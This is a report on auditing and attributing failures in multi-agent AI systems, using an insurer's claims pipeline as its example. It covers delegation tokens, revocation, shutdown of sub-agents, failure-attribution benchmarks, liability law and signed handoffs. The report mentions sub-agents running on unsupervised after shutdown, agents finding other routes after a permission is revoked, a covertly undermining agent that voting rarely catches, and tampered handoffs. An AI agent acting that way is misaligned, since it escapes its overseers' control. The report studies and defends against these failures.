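All these rules depend on the payment agent being able to tell who is giving it an instruction and on whose behalf. Many systems make this impossible by letting an agent use its owner's login. The bank's log then shows that the claims manager made the payment, whether she made it herself or an agent did. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls this impersonation. It recommends an access token, a digital pass that a program presents to a service, with separate entries for the person who delegated the authority and the agent using it.

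*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes a more detailed design that uses three tokens. The first identifies the user, as in an ordinary login. The second identifies the agent and can describe its capabilities and limitations. The third is a delegation token, which the user signs and which refers to the other two. It specifies what the agent may do, and when the permission expires or where a service can check whether the user has revoked it. A service that receives all three tokens can check that this person authorised this agent to do this task.

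Agents can also use such tokens to check one another. South and colleagues describe a hospital's agent that submits treatment details to an insurer's agent. If the insurer's agent can't verify whom it is dealing with, a third party could pose as the hospital and submit fraudulent claims.

South and colleagues also argue that a system should not rely on a language model to enforce limits written in ordinary language. The claims manager might write "pay routine water claims, but nothing suspicious". A program can enforce a list of claim types and a maximum amount, but "suspicious" has no fixed meaning. They propose that a model translate the instruction into structured rules, which the manager reviews and corrects before they take effect. They consider such rules most reliable for controlling access to particular resources, such as a database or an account, and less suitable for open-ended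 tasks.

The established standards don't yet support long delegation chains. According to *AI Identity* (2026), OAuth 2.0, the usual standard for letting one program access another on a user's behalf, assumes that a person is present to consent and that authority passes in a single step, from one program to one service. The claims system has at least two steps after the manager's grant, and she is not present for any of them. *AI Identity* found no widely deployed token format that carries a cryptographically verifiable delegation chain.

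| Standard or proposal | Status | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0, OpenID Connect and SAML | Adopted and widely used | Login and permission, designed around human users |
| Authorization specification of the Model Context Protocol | Emerging industry standard | Permission for an agent to use a tool, based on OAuth 2.1 |
| "OAuth for AI Agents on Behalf of Users" | Proposal | A token that names both the user and the agent |
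| AIMS, at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) | Draft, at an early stage in April 2026 | Work on agent identity |
| Delegation token of South and colleagues | Research proposal | A signed grant from a user to an agent |
| NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative | Programme launched in February 2026 | Work toward standards |

The Model Context Protocol connects agents to tools and data. The status listed for its authorization specification comes from *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026). A seller who advertises "standards-based delegation" could mean any document in this table, so the insurer should ask which one the product follows and whether it is final.

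Reid and colleagues are more optimistic, writing that mature standards already provide the technology to link an agent's actions to an accountable principal. This is compatible with the finding in *AI Identity*, because they are discussing a single organisation that controls all its agents. The insurer can give each of its own agents an identity, record a named owner for it and log who authorised each task. But the fraud checker's seller may use a different identity system, and Reid and colleagues acknowledge that no institution has clearly taken responsibility for making such systems work together.

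### A spending limit that changed during negotiations

Even a signed grant of authority from the right person can be out of date. Reid and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical company that authorises a purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware in an online marketplace. Maintenance problems stretch the negotiations over several days. During that time, the responsible person notices that she meant to authorise only $10,000 and corrects the limit in the company's access system. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit.

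With invented days and an invented price of $14,000, the sequence looks like this:

| Day | Event | Limit in force | Limit the agent relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | The agent checks its authority and starts negotiating | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Wednesday | The company corrects the limit | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Thursday | The agent agrees to pay $14,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |

An auditor will find that the purchase was $6,000 under the limit granted on Monday but $4,000 over the limit in force on Thursday. The seller had no way of knowing about the correction and may already have shipped the goods. The company can't cancel the deal by itself, so it has to use the marketplace's dispute process.

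The simplest remedy is for the agent to check its authority again immediately before it commits. The limit could still change in the brief interval between the check and the commitment. The company can remove that interval by combining the two into a single step, in which the access system either approves the purchase at the current limit or blocks it. An expiry time also helps, because an agent with a one-hour grant can rely on an outdated limit for at most an hour before it has to ask for a new grant.

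Reid and colleagues suggest two further measures for the marketplace. Both agents could issue a structured statement of the terms before they commit, so that the people responsible could review it. A cooling-off period would then give those people time to withdraw. These measures slow down every purchase, so a company that buys printer paper through an agent may reasonably want them only above a certain price.

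### Revocation and orphaned sub-agents

Revoking a permission is harder when several chains pass through the same agent. Suppose the payment agent also serves the insurer's motor claims, and the insurer suspends automatic payments on home claims after a wave of forged invoices. Switching off the payment agent would also stop payments on motor claims. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a system called VERA that can revoke a single link in the network of grants. A shared agent keeps its access as long as at least one independent chain of authority to it remains valid.

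The insurer then has to make sure that the payment agent can't use its motor authority to pay a home claim. If the agent has one general permission to use the bank account, revoking the home link won't stop it from paying home claims. Each payment has to carry the grant that authorizes it.

Stopping an agent creates a similar problem. If the insurer shuts down the orchestrator while the document reader and the payment agent are working, they may carry on without supervision. Reid and colleagues recommend that an orchestrator pass a shutdown signal on to its sub-agents. A crashed orchestrator can't send that signal, so the insurer also needs a time limit after which each sub-agent stops by itself, and a cap on how many sub-agents can run and how many resources they can use until then.

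### How to audit the chain

The auditor can carry out the first four steps below on records of past payments. The last two are live tests, which she should run on a copy of the system connected to a dummy bank account.

1. Select the actions. A random sample gives an idea of how common problems are. If 2% of payments lack a valid grant, a sample of 50 has about a 64% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 150 about a 95% chance. The auditor should add payments made soon after a limit changed, payments just below $5,000 and claims that the system paid in several parts.

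2. Recover every grant behind each action. She starts with the bank entry and works back through the payment agent, the orchestrator and the claims manager to the insurer. A missing grant is a finding even if the payment was correct. The search often fails where several people share a login, or where an agent serves several people and the log doesn't record whose task it was doing. Identities also have to distinguish between copies of an agent, since forty document readers may be running at once.

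3. Compare the scopes. For each grant, she checks the task, limits, expiry and right to delegate against the grant above it, and asks whether the task needed that much. She also adds up grants that came from the same source. Two payments of $4,500 on one claim each respect a $5,000 limit, but together they exceed it.

4. Check the authority in force at the moment of action. This requires a dated history of every limit and revocation, because the current settings reveal nothing about last Thursday. The clocks of the access system and the payment log also have to agree. The server purchase would pass the comparison with its original grant and fail here.

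5. Revoke a permission mid-task. The auditor lets the orchestrator authorise a payment and cancels the permission before the payment agent acts. She repeats this while the payment is waiting in a queue and while the agent is retrying after an error. The system should refuse the payment each time and record why. She measures how long the permission remained usable after she revoked it and checks whether the agent found another route to the account.

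6. Stop the orchestrator while its sub-agents are working. She does this once with an orderly shutdown and once by simulating a crash, then watches for any further tool calls, messages or changes to the claim file. The orderly shutdown tests whether the signal reaches the sub-agents, and the crash tests whether their time limits work.

She can confirm that the insurer stops sending extracts when it revokes the fraud checker's access, but she can't see whether the seller's servers keep processing extracts they have already received. To trace authority across the two firms, Reid and colleagues recommend a shared identity system, a log that neither firm can alter unnoticed, and a signature from each firm on the record of its own agents' actions.

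### What a complete, signed chain cannot show

As Reid and colleagues point out, a signature on a record shows that the signer committed itself to the record's accuracy. It doesn't prove that the recorded action took place. To confirm that a payment was made, for example, an auditor should check the bank statement. Similarly, B's signed report on C proves that B vouched for C's work, but the work may still be bad.

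An auditor also cannot tell from the chain whether anyone thought about an approval before giving it. South and colleagues warn of "prompt fatigue", in which people who get frequent requests start granting them without proper review. A claims handler who approves two hundred payments in an afternoon leaves two hundred valid records, whether or not they reviewed each one.

An authorised instruction may still be unwise. Delegation records can show that the claims manager had the authority to let an agent settle claims based on a blurred invoice, but not whether the insurer should have allowed it. An agent may also misunderstand an instruction while staying within its permissions. For example, the manager may have meant "water damage" to exclude slow leaks, while the orchestrator pays for them. Between firms, even a structured field can cause this problem, because "authorised" may mean "approved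 for payment" to one firm and "approved for review" to the other.

Tomašev and colleagues worry that agents in a long chain will carry out any request that doesn't violate a rule, so a small misunderstanding at the top passes down unchallenged. When a request is permitted but ambiguous in context, they want agents to question it or ask a human. Their framework leaves open how reliably current agents would do this, which is an empirical question.

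In the case of the forged plumber's invoice, the delegation audit might find nothing wrong, even though the insurer paid for water damage to a floor that was never wet. The manager had authority to delegate, the orchestrator stayed within its $5,000 limit, the payment agent sent exactly $4,300 to the right account, and every grant was in force at the time.

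## Finding which agent caused a failure and who answers for it

The delegation audit found every grant valid, but the insurer still paid $4,300 for a floor that was never wet. Its engineers want to know which step caused the payment so they can fix that step. Its auditors want to know which principal authorised it, which they can read from the delegation chain. Its lawyers want to know who has to answer for the loss under the law or the company's own rules. Each group may identify a different party. The fraud checker may have caused the payment by returning a wrong verdict, the claims manager authorised it by delegating to the orchestrator, and the insurer may have to bear the loss because its contract excuses the seller for missed forgeries.

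### The counterfactual test

To find the cause, an investigator can ask what would have happened if one step had gone differently. A step is decisive if correcting it alone would have turned failure into success.

The document reader gave the date on the blurred invoice as "probably 14 March, last digit unclear", and the orchestrator shortened this to "14 March". The document reader's misreading was decisive, because the system would have refused the claim if the document reader had given the true date, 11 March, which was before the policy began. The orchestrator's summary may also have been decisive, because the policy checker might have requested a clearer copy if the summary had included the doubt about the date.

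Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) formally defined this test in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*. *Z* is 1 for a run that fails and 0 for one that succeeds. The investigator replaces the action at step *t* with a correct one, leaves all earlier steps alone, adjusts the later steps to fit, and checks whether *Z* changes from 1 to 0. If several steps pass the test, Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest, which here is the document reader's step.

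Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, instead blame a later agent if its job was to catch the mistake, because the run could still have succeeded until that agent missed it. Under their rule, if a forged invoice gets paid, the fraud checker is at fault rather than the document reader that passed it on. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) separates the decisive step from the origin, the earliest step at which the run went off course in a way that led to the failure. Two investigators can therefore read the same trace correctly and still name different agents for the same payment.

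### Two errors that are each enough

Now suppose a claim is genuine. The repair costs $4,800 and the excess is $500, so the insurer owes $4,300. The document reader misreads the cost as $4,900, the policy checker doesn't subtract the excess, and the system pays $4,900.

| Error corrected | Payment | Right amount? |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | $4,900 | No |
| Document reader's only | $4,800 | No |
| Policy checker's only | $4,400 | No |
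| Both | $4,300 | Yes |

Either error alone makes the payment wrong, so correcting only one changes the amount but still leaves a failure. Under the strict test, neither step is decisive. The formal definition can avoid this result because Zhang and colleagues let the investigator adjust the later steps "to ensure correctness". If those adjustments include restoring the forgotten excess, the document reader's error becomes decisive, but only because it came first.

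The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, handles such cases better. The investigator starts from a run without errors, adds the errors one at a time, and notes how much each changes the outcome. She then averages over every possible order. If the document reader's error comes first, it turns a right payment into a wrong one and scores 1, and the policy checker's error adds nothing. In the other order the scores are reversed. Each error therefore gets

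½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½

The equal split depends on what she measures. If she counts dollars overpaid, the document reader's error adds $100 in either order and the policy checker's adds $500, so their shares become one-sixth and five-sixths. The calculation also requires outcomes for combinations of errors that never happened. Five possible errors make 32 combinations, and she would have to rerun the system or guess for nearly all of them.

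Neither split settles who is responsible. A Shapley share measures an error's effect on the outcome, but responsibility also depends on what each party could and should have done. The digit may have been unreadable for anyone, whereas a policy checker that leaves out an excess stated in the contract has failed at its main task. A manager might also decide that the real mistake was launching the system without a check on the final sum.

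### How often automated methods find the right step

Long traces are slow to read, so researchers have tried using language models to read them. Zhang and colleagues built a dataset for this, Who&When, with 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. The systems were trying to answer practical questions from two benchmarks, GAIA and AssistantBench. An algorithm had assembled the agents for 126 of the runs, and the other 58 came from Magentic-One, a human-designed system. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels and discussed those until they agreed.

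Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4o look for the agent at fault in three ways. It read the whole trace at once, read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake, or repeatedly chose the half of the trace it judged to contain the error. The averages below cover both groups of systems, and runs where GPT-4o was and wasn't given the right answer to the original question.

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
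|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Whole trace at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |

The accuracies of 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step come from two different methods, though both are listed in the abstract under "the best method". The method that was best at identifying the agent did worse than chance at identifying the step. On the longest traces, step accuracy fell to almost zero for all three methods.

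All three methods correctly identified which of Magentic-One's agents caused the most failures, even though they were often wrong about individual runs. An insurer could use such a method to decide which agent to repair first, but not to settle a disputed claim.

GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer methods score much higher on the same 184 runs. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first maps which steps used the results of earlier ones, then follows each suspicious step back to its sources and forward to its effects before choosing a culprit. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes DuoTrace, a filter that selects the most unusual fifth of the steps and passes them, with their immediate neighbours, to another attribution method. DuoTrace worked best with CORRECT, a method that draws on patterns from past errors.

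| Method | Model | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trace at once | GLM-5.2 | 62.5% | 17.9% |
| One step at a time | GLM-5.2 | 46.7% | 27.2% |
| Repeated halving | GLM-5.2 | 54.9% | 31.5% |
| DeFA | GLM-5.2 | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| CORRECT with DuoTrace | Qwen3.5-plus | 72.3% | 50.0% |

Because the models differ, the last two rows don't show which method is better. The same paper also tested an earlier method, based partly on Shapley values, which named the right agent in 51.1% of runs. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) and *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) each claim the best step accuracy on Who&When. Luo and colleagues compared their method with ten others but not with DeFA, so it is unclear which method has the best step accuracy. They also gave the model the right answer to each question, which an insurer may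 not have when investigating a disputed claim.

Even the best of these results is a poor basis for blaming anyone. DeFA finds the step that caused the failure in about half of all runs, but in only 17.2% of runs with 33 to 130 steps.

Scores also depend heavily on the kind of failure. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small ranking program that found the right step in 90.9% of runs where researchers had deliberately inserted the faults. The same method reached 27.1% on naturally occurring failures. A buyer told that a product locates 90% of errors should therefore ask whether those errors were inserted or occurred naturally.

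### Having the agents diagnose the failure

*POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026) uses the system's own agents to investigate its failures. A separate model first lists every component that could have failed, including hardware and people. Each agent then reviews its own part in the run and reports anything unusual. The agents read one another's reports, question one another and vote privately. A program adds up the votes to identify a component, but not the step where the failure occurred.

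On 121 of the Who&When runs, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the model, the full procedure identified the right agent in 57.9% of cases, compared with 30.6% for a single model that read the whole trace. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues removed the shared reports and the questioning, accuracy was 55.4%, which was not significantly lower. Across their tests, this shorter version cost roughly a half to a sixth as much as the full procedure.

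In a simulated trading firm with twelve agents, sharing reports made the agents worse at identifying which of them was faulty. They identified the faulty agent in 85.3% of runs when they voted independently, but in only 36.3% when they read one another's reports first. Questioning raised the figure only to 66.7%. The agents usually still voted for the true culprit, but they also voted for another agent whose data contained a conspicuous but harmless oddity that most reports had mentioned. Voting rarely exposed an agent that appeared to do its job while undermining it, and the full procedure caught that fault in 3 of 51 runs across three models.

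These scores shouldn't be ranked against DeFA's, because they cover fewer runs and use a different scoring rule. Reading the whole trace at once scored 30.6% here and 62.5% in the tests by Deng and colleagues. POIROT's vote-counting program is also given the number of components at fault, which a real investigator wouldn't know. Even with this help, its accuracy in a simulated rehabilitation clinic fell from 68.0% with one fault to 29.0% with several.

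The insurer could try the shorter version on the four agents it built. The fraud checker could take part only if its seller agreed.

### What better logs can repair

Some traces contain too little for anyone to find the cause. Chen and colleagues examined the 184 runs in Who&When, which record what each agent produced but not what it received, and concluded that the failure can't be reliably attributed in at least 21% of them. In the claims system, a log of outputs would show that the policy checker answered "covered, $4,300 payable", but not whether it had received the words "last digit unclear".

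Chen and colleagues therefore collected 220 failures with complete records, including each agent's inputs, configuration and tool results. Using these records, an automated investigator identified the right component in 66% of cases and the right step in 30%. When they withheld the inputs and system descriptions, the figures fell to 54% and 17%. Human experts also found the task hard. Their first labels for the decisive step had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.64, a measure of agreement on the same scale as Cohen's kappa.

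An investigator can also test a suspicion by rerunning the system. *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (2026) describes DoVer, a method that changes an intermediate state and checks whether the failure disappears. When Chen and colleagues added reruns to their complete records, step accuracy rose from 30% to 33%.

One rerun proves little, because the same input can produce different outputs. Suppose the insurer corrects the date and gets the right payment in nine reruns out of ten, but also gets it in four out of ten without the correction. The correction then helped in about half the runs, and the original failure was partly bad luck. To run this test, the insurer has to keep the model versions, the agents' instructions, and copies of the claim file and contract database as they were that morning.

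Sometimes the decisive step lies outside the insurer's records. After the forged invoice, the insurer can check whether its orchestrator's extract contained the details that would have exposed the forgery. If it didn't, the extract may have been the decisive error. If it did, the error happened on the seller's servers, and more logging by the insurer won't help.

### Failures without a decisive step

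A complete trace may also contain no decisive step, as when the policy checker kept querying an odd date until the document reader misread it. Suppose an investigator corrects the third reading, which produced the false date. The corrected date is still before the start of the policy, so the policy checker asks for a fourth reading and the error is only postponed. The cause is a rule that allows unlimited questions about dates that count against the claim and none about dates that favour it. The investigator has to change the rule to test that explanation, because correcting any single step would not reveal it.

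A report that names one culprit for such a failure is misleading. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) addresses this ambiguity with a benchmark that records experts' labels from several perspectives and a way to score methods against all of them. The insurer could similarly list each step or rule that contributed to the failure, along with the result of correcting it.

### Liability across several companies

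Uncertainty about the cause becomes a legal problem when the agents belong to different firms. In a June 2026 post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Anita Srinivasan argued that the law on AI liability assumes a single agent with an identifiable developer and a person who authorised it to act. She described a chain in which company X's agent hands work to company Y's, which calls company Z's, and the harm comes from their interaction. Three legal doctrines then run into difficulty:

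- **Component parts.** Product liability law distinguishes the maker of a part from the firm that assembles the product, and it assumes that somebody chose the parts in advance. An orchestrator may choose them while it runs. A court would have to decide whether its developer "assembled" a product whose parts the developer never specified.
- **Authorisation.** A principal can be liable for what an agent does with its authority. If agents pass work on across company boundaries by themselves, the principal may not even know which agents acted on its behalf.
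- **Joint liability.** Courts can hold several parties liable for one harm, but to divide the fault they need evidence of what each contributed. Without a record of every handoff, an injured person may be unable to show which agent caused the harm.

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, addresses only part of this. According to Srinivasan, it bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. She objects that when three companies are involved, the law doesn't specify which of them loses this defence. Going by the words she quotes, all three seem to lose it. The larger gap is that the rule, as she describes it, doesn't divide the loss among them.

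The European Union's AI Act divides duties mainly between providers, which develop AI systems or put them on the market, and deployers, which use them. The insurer may be both the deployer of the fraud checker it bought and the provider of the claims system it built around that checker. Srinivasan is concerned that when an agent calls another company's tool while it runs, responsibility is spread across model providers, system providers, deployers and tool providers, none of which can see the whole chain.

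The Act requires risk management, logging and human oversight for high-risk systems, and the logs could supply some of the missing evidence. These duties are not yet in force because an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). An insurer would also have to establish whether its claims system counts as high-risk.

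Srinivasan wants legislators to require a log of every handoff, a verifiable identity that links each agent to its developer, and explicit rules for dividing liability. The results of Chen and colleagues partly support the logging requirement. Logs of what passed between agents would give courts much better evidence, but an expert witness with a complete trace may still be unable to identify the decisive step.

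### Contracts and named owners

Her argument is weaker for systems like the insurer's. The insurer chose its fraud checker in advance and signed a contract for it, so it is clear who assembled the system. The two firms can also agree on who pays without agreeing on what went wrong. For example, the seller might promise to refund 30% of any payment on a claim that its checker marked "low risk" but the insurer later proved fraudulent. For the forged invoice, it would owe $1,290. The insurer would have to produce the verdict and proof of the forgery, without anyone reconstructing what happened on the seller's servers.

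Inside the insurer, a named owner can do the same job. If the claims manager answers for every payment the system makes, she has to explain the loss, compensate anyone it harmed and get the system repaired, whichever agent was at fault. A policyholder whose genuine claim the system refuses can pursue the insurer, because her contract is with the insurer, and she shouldn't have to work out which of five agents misread her invoice.

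An owner who answers for everything may have no control over the fraud checker's model or its updates. A refund also doesn't stop the next forged invoice from getting through, so the engineers still need to find the cause. A contract binds only the firms that signed it. In what Reid and colleagues call open environments, if an orchestrator picks an unknown agent, the orchestrator's owner may have no contract to enforce.

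One of Srinivasan's options for dividing liability would suit that case. Legislators could presume that the developer of the orchestrating agent is primarily responsible unless it proves otherwise. An injured person could then bring a claim before anyone had identified the decisive step, and the developer would have a strong reason to keep the logs it needs to recover money from the other firms.

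## Whether messages and shared records can be relied on

Even a complete trace records only what one agent sent to another. If the insurer's log contains the message "date of loss: 14 March", an investigator knows that the policy checker received it. She still has to find out who wrote it, whether anyone changed it on the way and whether the date is correct.

### Four properties of a message

The payment agent receives an instruction to pay $4,300 for the ruined floor. Before it pays, four things should be true: the instruction came from the orchestrator, nobody altered it, the orchestrator is authorised to order this payment, and the insurer owes the money. The instruction that resulted from the forged plumber's invoice met the first three conditions, but the insurer owed nothing.

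| Property | What can establish it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The named sender wrote it | A digital signature made with a key that only this sender holds | Whether someone stole the key or misled the sender |
| Nobody altered it | The same signature, which fails if a single character changes | Mistakes the sender made before signing |
| The sender may give this instruction | Access rules and a valid grant of authority | Whether the instruction is sensible |
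| The content is true | A check against evidence that does not come from the sender | Whether that evidence is itself reliable |

Provenance, the record of who produced a piece of information and from what evidence, helps a checker verify the information but doesn't make it true. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) notes that without provenance, the reader of a free-form summary can't tell statements that system records confirm from statements that rest on one worker's memory.

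Signatures identify a sender only if each agent has its own key. If the insurer's four agents shared one, a valid signature would show that one of them wrote the message, but not which. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Safe*, also distinguish signatures from mutual TLS, in which two services confirm each other's identity and protect the traffic between them. That protection ends wherever an intermediary receives the message, whereas a signature can still be checked after the message has waited in a queue or a log. However, an attacker could resend last week's genuine payment instruction with its signature intact, so the signed text needs to include the claim number and a code that the system accepts only once.

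### A free-text handoff and a structured one

The document reader might hand off its findings in free text, such as "Washing-machine hose burst on 14 March and ruined the floor. Repair costs $4,800." A structured version has required fields, a source for each value and an explicit "unknown".

| Field | Value | Source | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of loss | Unknown: 11, 14 or 17 March | Plumber's invoice, date line | Last digit unreadable |
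| Cause of damage | Burst washing-machine hose | Plumber's invoice, first line | Legible, not confirmed elsewhere |
| Cost of repair | $4,800 | Flooring quote, total | Legible, not confirmed elsewhere |

One of the possible dates falls before the policy began. If the date field contains "unknown", an ordinary program can send the claim to a human handler. The free-text version would have been passed on without that check. The option to enter "unknown" matters as much as the field itself, because the document reader may guess if the form requires a date. A program can also catch values that the document reader made up by searching each document for the words given as the source.

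These checks don't catch a well-made forgery. If a fraudster writes "replaced burst hose" on a false invoice and the document reader copies it correctly, the claim passes because the source exists and the words match. Someone has to check the claim against other evidence, for example by phoning the plumber on a number from a public register or sending an assessor to see the floor.

Structured handoffs can also fail to preserve restrictions on how agents may use a fact. In *Facts Without Rules* (2026), Chen, Zhu and colleagues compared five kinds of handoff, from open-ended summaries to a schema with separate fields for facts and restrictions. They report that the schema did not reliably outperform free text. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) tested handoffs that were shortened but kept their fields. The restriction survived in 52 of 72 cases and lost its force in the other 20, although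 no agent went on to take the forbidden action. In the claims system, "do not pay until a handler confirms the date" might shrink to "date to be confirmed".

### What signing and checking add

Chen, Zhu and colleagues tested structure, checking and signatures separately. They wrote 48 artificial tasks, each with two mandatory requirements, about IT access, finance approvals and new suppliers. In each task, an orchestrator read the request and handed it to two workers and a merging agent, and the merging agent made the final decision.

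In the most elaborate version, the orchestrator quoted each requirement word for word and added a rule that a program could check. The program discarded any quotation that did not appear in the request, signed the resulting list and later compared the decision with that list. If the decision broke a rule, the merging agent had one chance to repair it before the system refused to act. The figures below are for Qwen3-8B, a small model.

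| Form of handoff | Violated a requirement, no attacker | Violated a requirement, handoff altered on the way | Correct decision, no attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 62.5% | 91.7% | 37.5% |
| Structured fields | 56.2% | 91.7% | 43.8% |
| Structured fields, checked by a language model | 18.8% | 52.1% | 35.4% |
| Testable list, unsigned | 14.6% | 79.2% | 47.9% |
| Testable list, signed | 14.6% | 0% | 43.8% |

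Structure alone made little difference. Checking prevented many bad decisions, but mostly by stopping the system from acting. Even with no attacker, the system refused 39.6% of tasks when it used the signed list. When someone altered the list, the signature exposed the change and the system refused nearly every task. An insurer using this system would be safe from false instructions but would pay almost nobody until it repaired the channel.

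The signature did not protect against mistakes made before signing. When the researchers added one misleading line at that stage, violations with the signed list rose from 14.6% to 37.5% for Qwen3-8B, from 11.1% to 63.9% for gpt-oss-20b and from 16.7% to 97.2% for gemma-4-12b. In all of these violations, the list was already wrong when the program signed it. A screening program blocked all of them, but it also refused 11.1% to 45.8% of honest requests, depending on the model. That result is a best case, because the researchers had derived the screening program's word lists from the attacks used to test it.

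A program was better than a language model at checking decisions against a list, catching 78.7% of 61 bad decisions by Qwen3-8B, while the language model caught 59.0%. But the large benefit of checking may be limited to weak models. With no attacker, gpt-oss-20b violated requirements in 2.8% of runs with plain structured fields and 11.1% with the signed list, and gemma-4-12b showed a similar pattern. Chen, Zhu and colleagues did not test whether those differences were more than chance. An insurer with a stronger orchestrator should measure the benefit on its own claims before paying for it.

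### How exchanges between agents fail

Agents that exchange messages can also go wrong together. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied debates on questions from finance, medicine, ethics, coding and other fields. In most tasks, each agent first answered alone, then saw the others' answers, explanations and stated confidence and could revise its own, for up to five rounds.

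Of 7,300 runs, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer, and 3,211 of those had lasted more than one round. The researchers used language models to sort the errors in these runs into six categories, and a run could fall into more than one. Recovery failures appeared in 94.9% of the runs and consensus failures in 83.4%. The next table compares failed runs with 500 successful ones. Its percentages differ slightly from these because it leaves out the coding tasks and weights the rest differently.

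| Category | Example | Successful runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery and correction | Keeping a wrong interpretation after a correction | 37% | 94% |
| Consensus and decision | Agreeing before anyone has checked the evidence | 51% | 93% |
| Coordination and orchestration | A moderator mishandles the debate | 14% | 53% |
| Tool and evidence use | Ignoring a tool's result | 39% | 38% |
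| Reasoning and task understanding | Misreading the question | 35% | 35% |
| Communication and deliberation | Barely challenging weak reasoning | 35% | 18% |

Pitre and colleagues conclude that successful teams also make mistakes but recover from them. The gap between successful and failed teams is probably overstated, because the labelling model had the outcome for the failed runs but not for the successful ones. A debate that ends with a wrong answer has also, almost by definition, failed to recover. The six categories look sound, because when people described errors in 200 failed runs without seeing the list, 98.1% of the errors fitted one of them.

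A program trained on 304 debates was moderately good at predicting errors one round before they began, using only changes in the agents' answers and stated confidence.

| Error to predict | Warnings that were right | Errors caught in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Premature agreement | 60% | 69% |
| Disagreement that nobody resolves | 52% | 70% |
| No recovery after an agent answers "unknown" | 88% | 74% |

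These figures don't support the claim in the paper's introduction that the share of errors caught is "very high". A crude rule that warned whenever agents disagreed caught 97% of premature agreements, but fewer than half of its warnings were right. For the last error in the table, warning whenever an agent abstained caught 92% of cases, and 74% of those warnings were right. An explicit "unknown" in a handoff is therefore useful as a warning as well as a record.

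A stated confidence score is less useful, because the agents grew more confident even when they were wrong. Letting agents look up sources had the largest effect of any design choice, cutting failures from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that required combining several facts. The corpus consists of debates, so it can't show how often agents fail when using a shared claim file.

### When agents stop checking one another

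Verifying every message would be slow and expensive, so an orchestrator has to decide which agents to check. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Yujiao Chen (2026) measured that decision with a game. Four agents each know the answer to one puzzle and must combine their answers into a password. Checking another agent's puzzle costs one of four coins. A wrong password kills the agent that submits it, and if nobody submits one, the game removes an agent at random. Three agents run on the model under test, and the fourth follows a script that determines when it is wrong.

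Chen defines a model as trusting its partner if it checks less than the same model does without memory of earlier games. The table gives average checks per game. Its last column is a rough calculation from the paper's averages and covers only the teammates that never followed the script.

| Model | No memory | Partner always right | Partner wrong in first game only | Share of checks aimed at partner: no memory → after failure | Checks on other teammates: partner always right → after failure |
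|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 | 24% → 25% | 1.2 → 1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 | 24% → 25% | 1.7 → 1.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 | 7% → 48% | 0.4 → 0.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 | 3% → 28% | 0.6 → 2.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 | 14% → 20% | 1.1 → 1.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 | 26% → 22% | 4.3 → 4.0 |

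Four models came to check a reliable partner 58% to 85% less often. GPT-5.4-mini changed less, and Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed. Checking increased when a partner that had been right for three games was then wrong for two, from 1.33 to 2.51 checks per game for Opus and from 2.20 to 2.87 for Sonnet.

Chen concludes that GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro focus their checks on the partner that failed, while Opus and Sonnet re-check the whole team, including agents that never failed. That conclusion is based on the share of checks aimed at the failed partner. The models rank differently by number of checks. Gemini 3.1 Pro roughly tripled its checks on blameless teammates, while Sonnet's stayed almost unchanged after a single early failure. Some of this wider checking is reasonable, because the agents never saw who had given a wrong answer and had to infer it from conflicting answers or a teammate's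 death. In the claims system, wider checking would mean extra queries to a reliable policy checker after the document reader had made a mistake.

Trust returned more slowly than it had formed. Both models also aimed a larger share of their checks at the partner when failures came close together. After two wrong answers in a row, Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at the partner, compared with 24% when the two came several games apart. For Opus, the figures were 53% and 37%.

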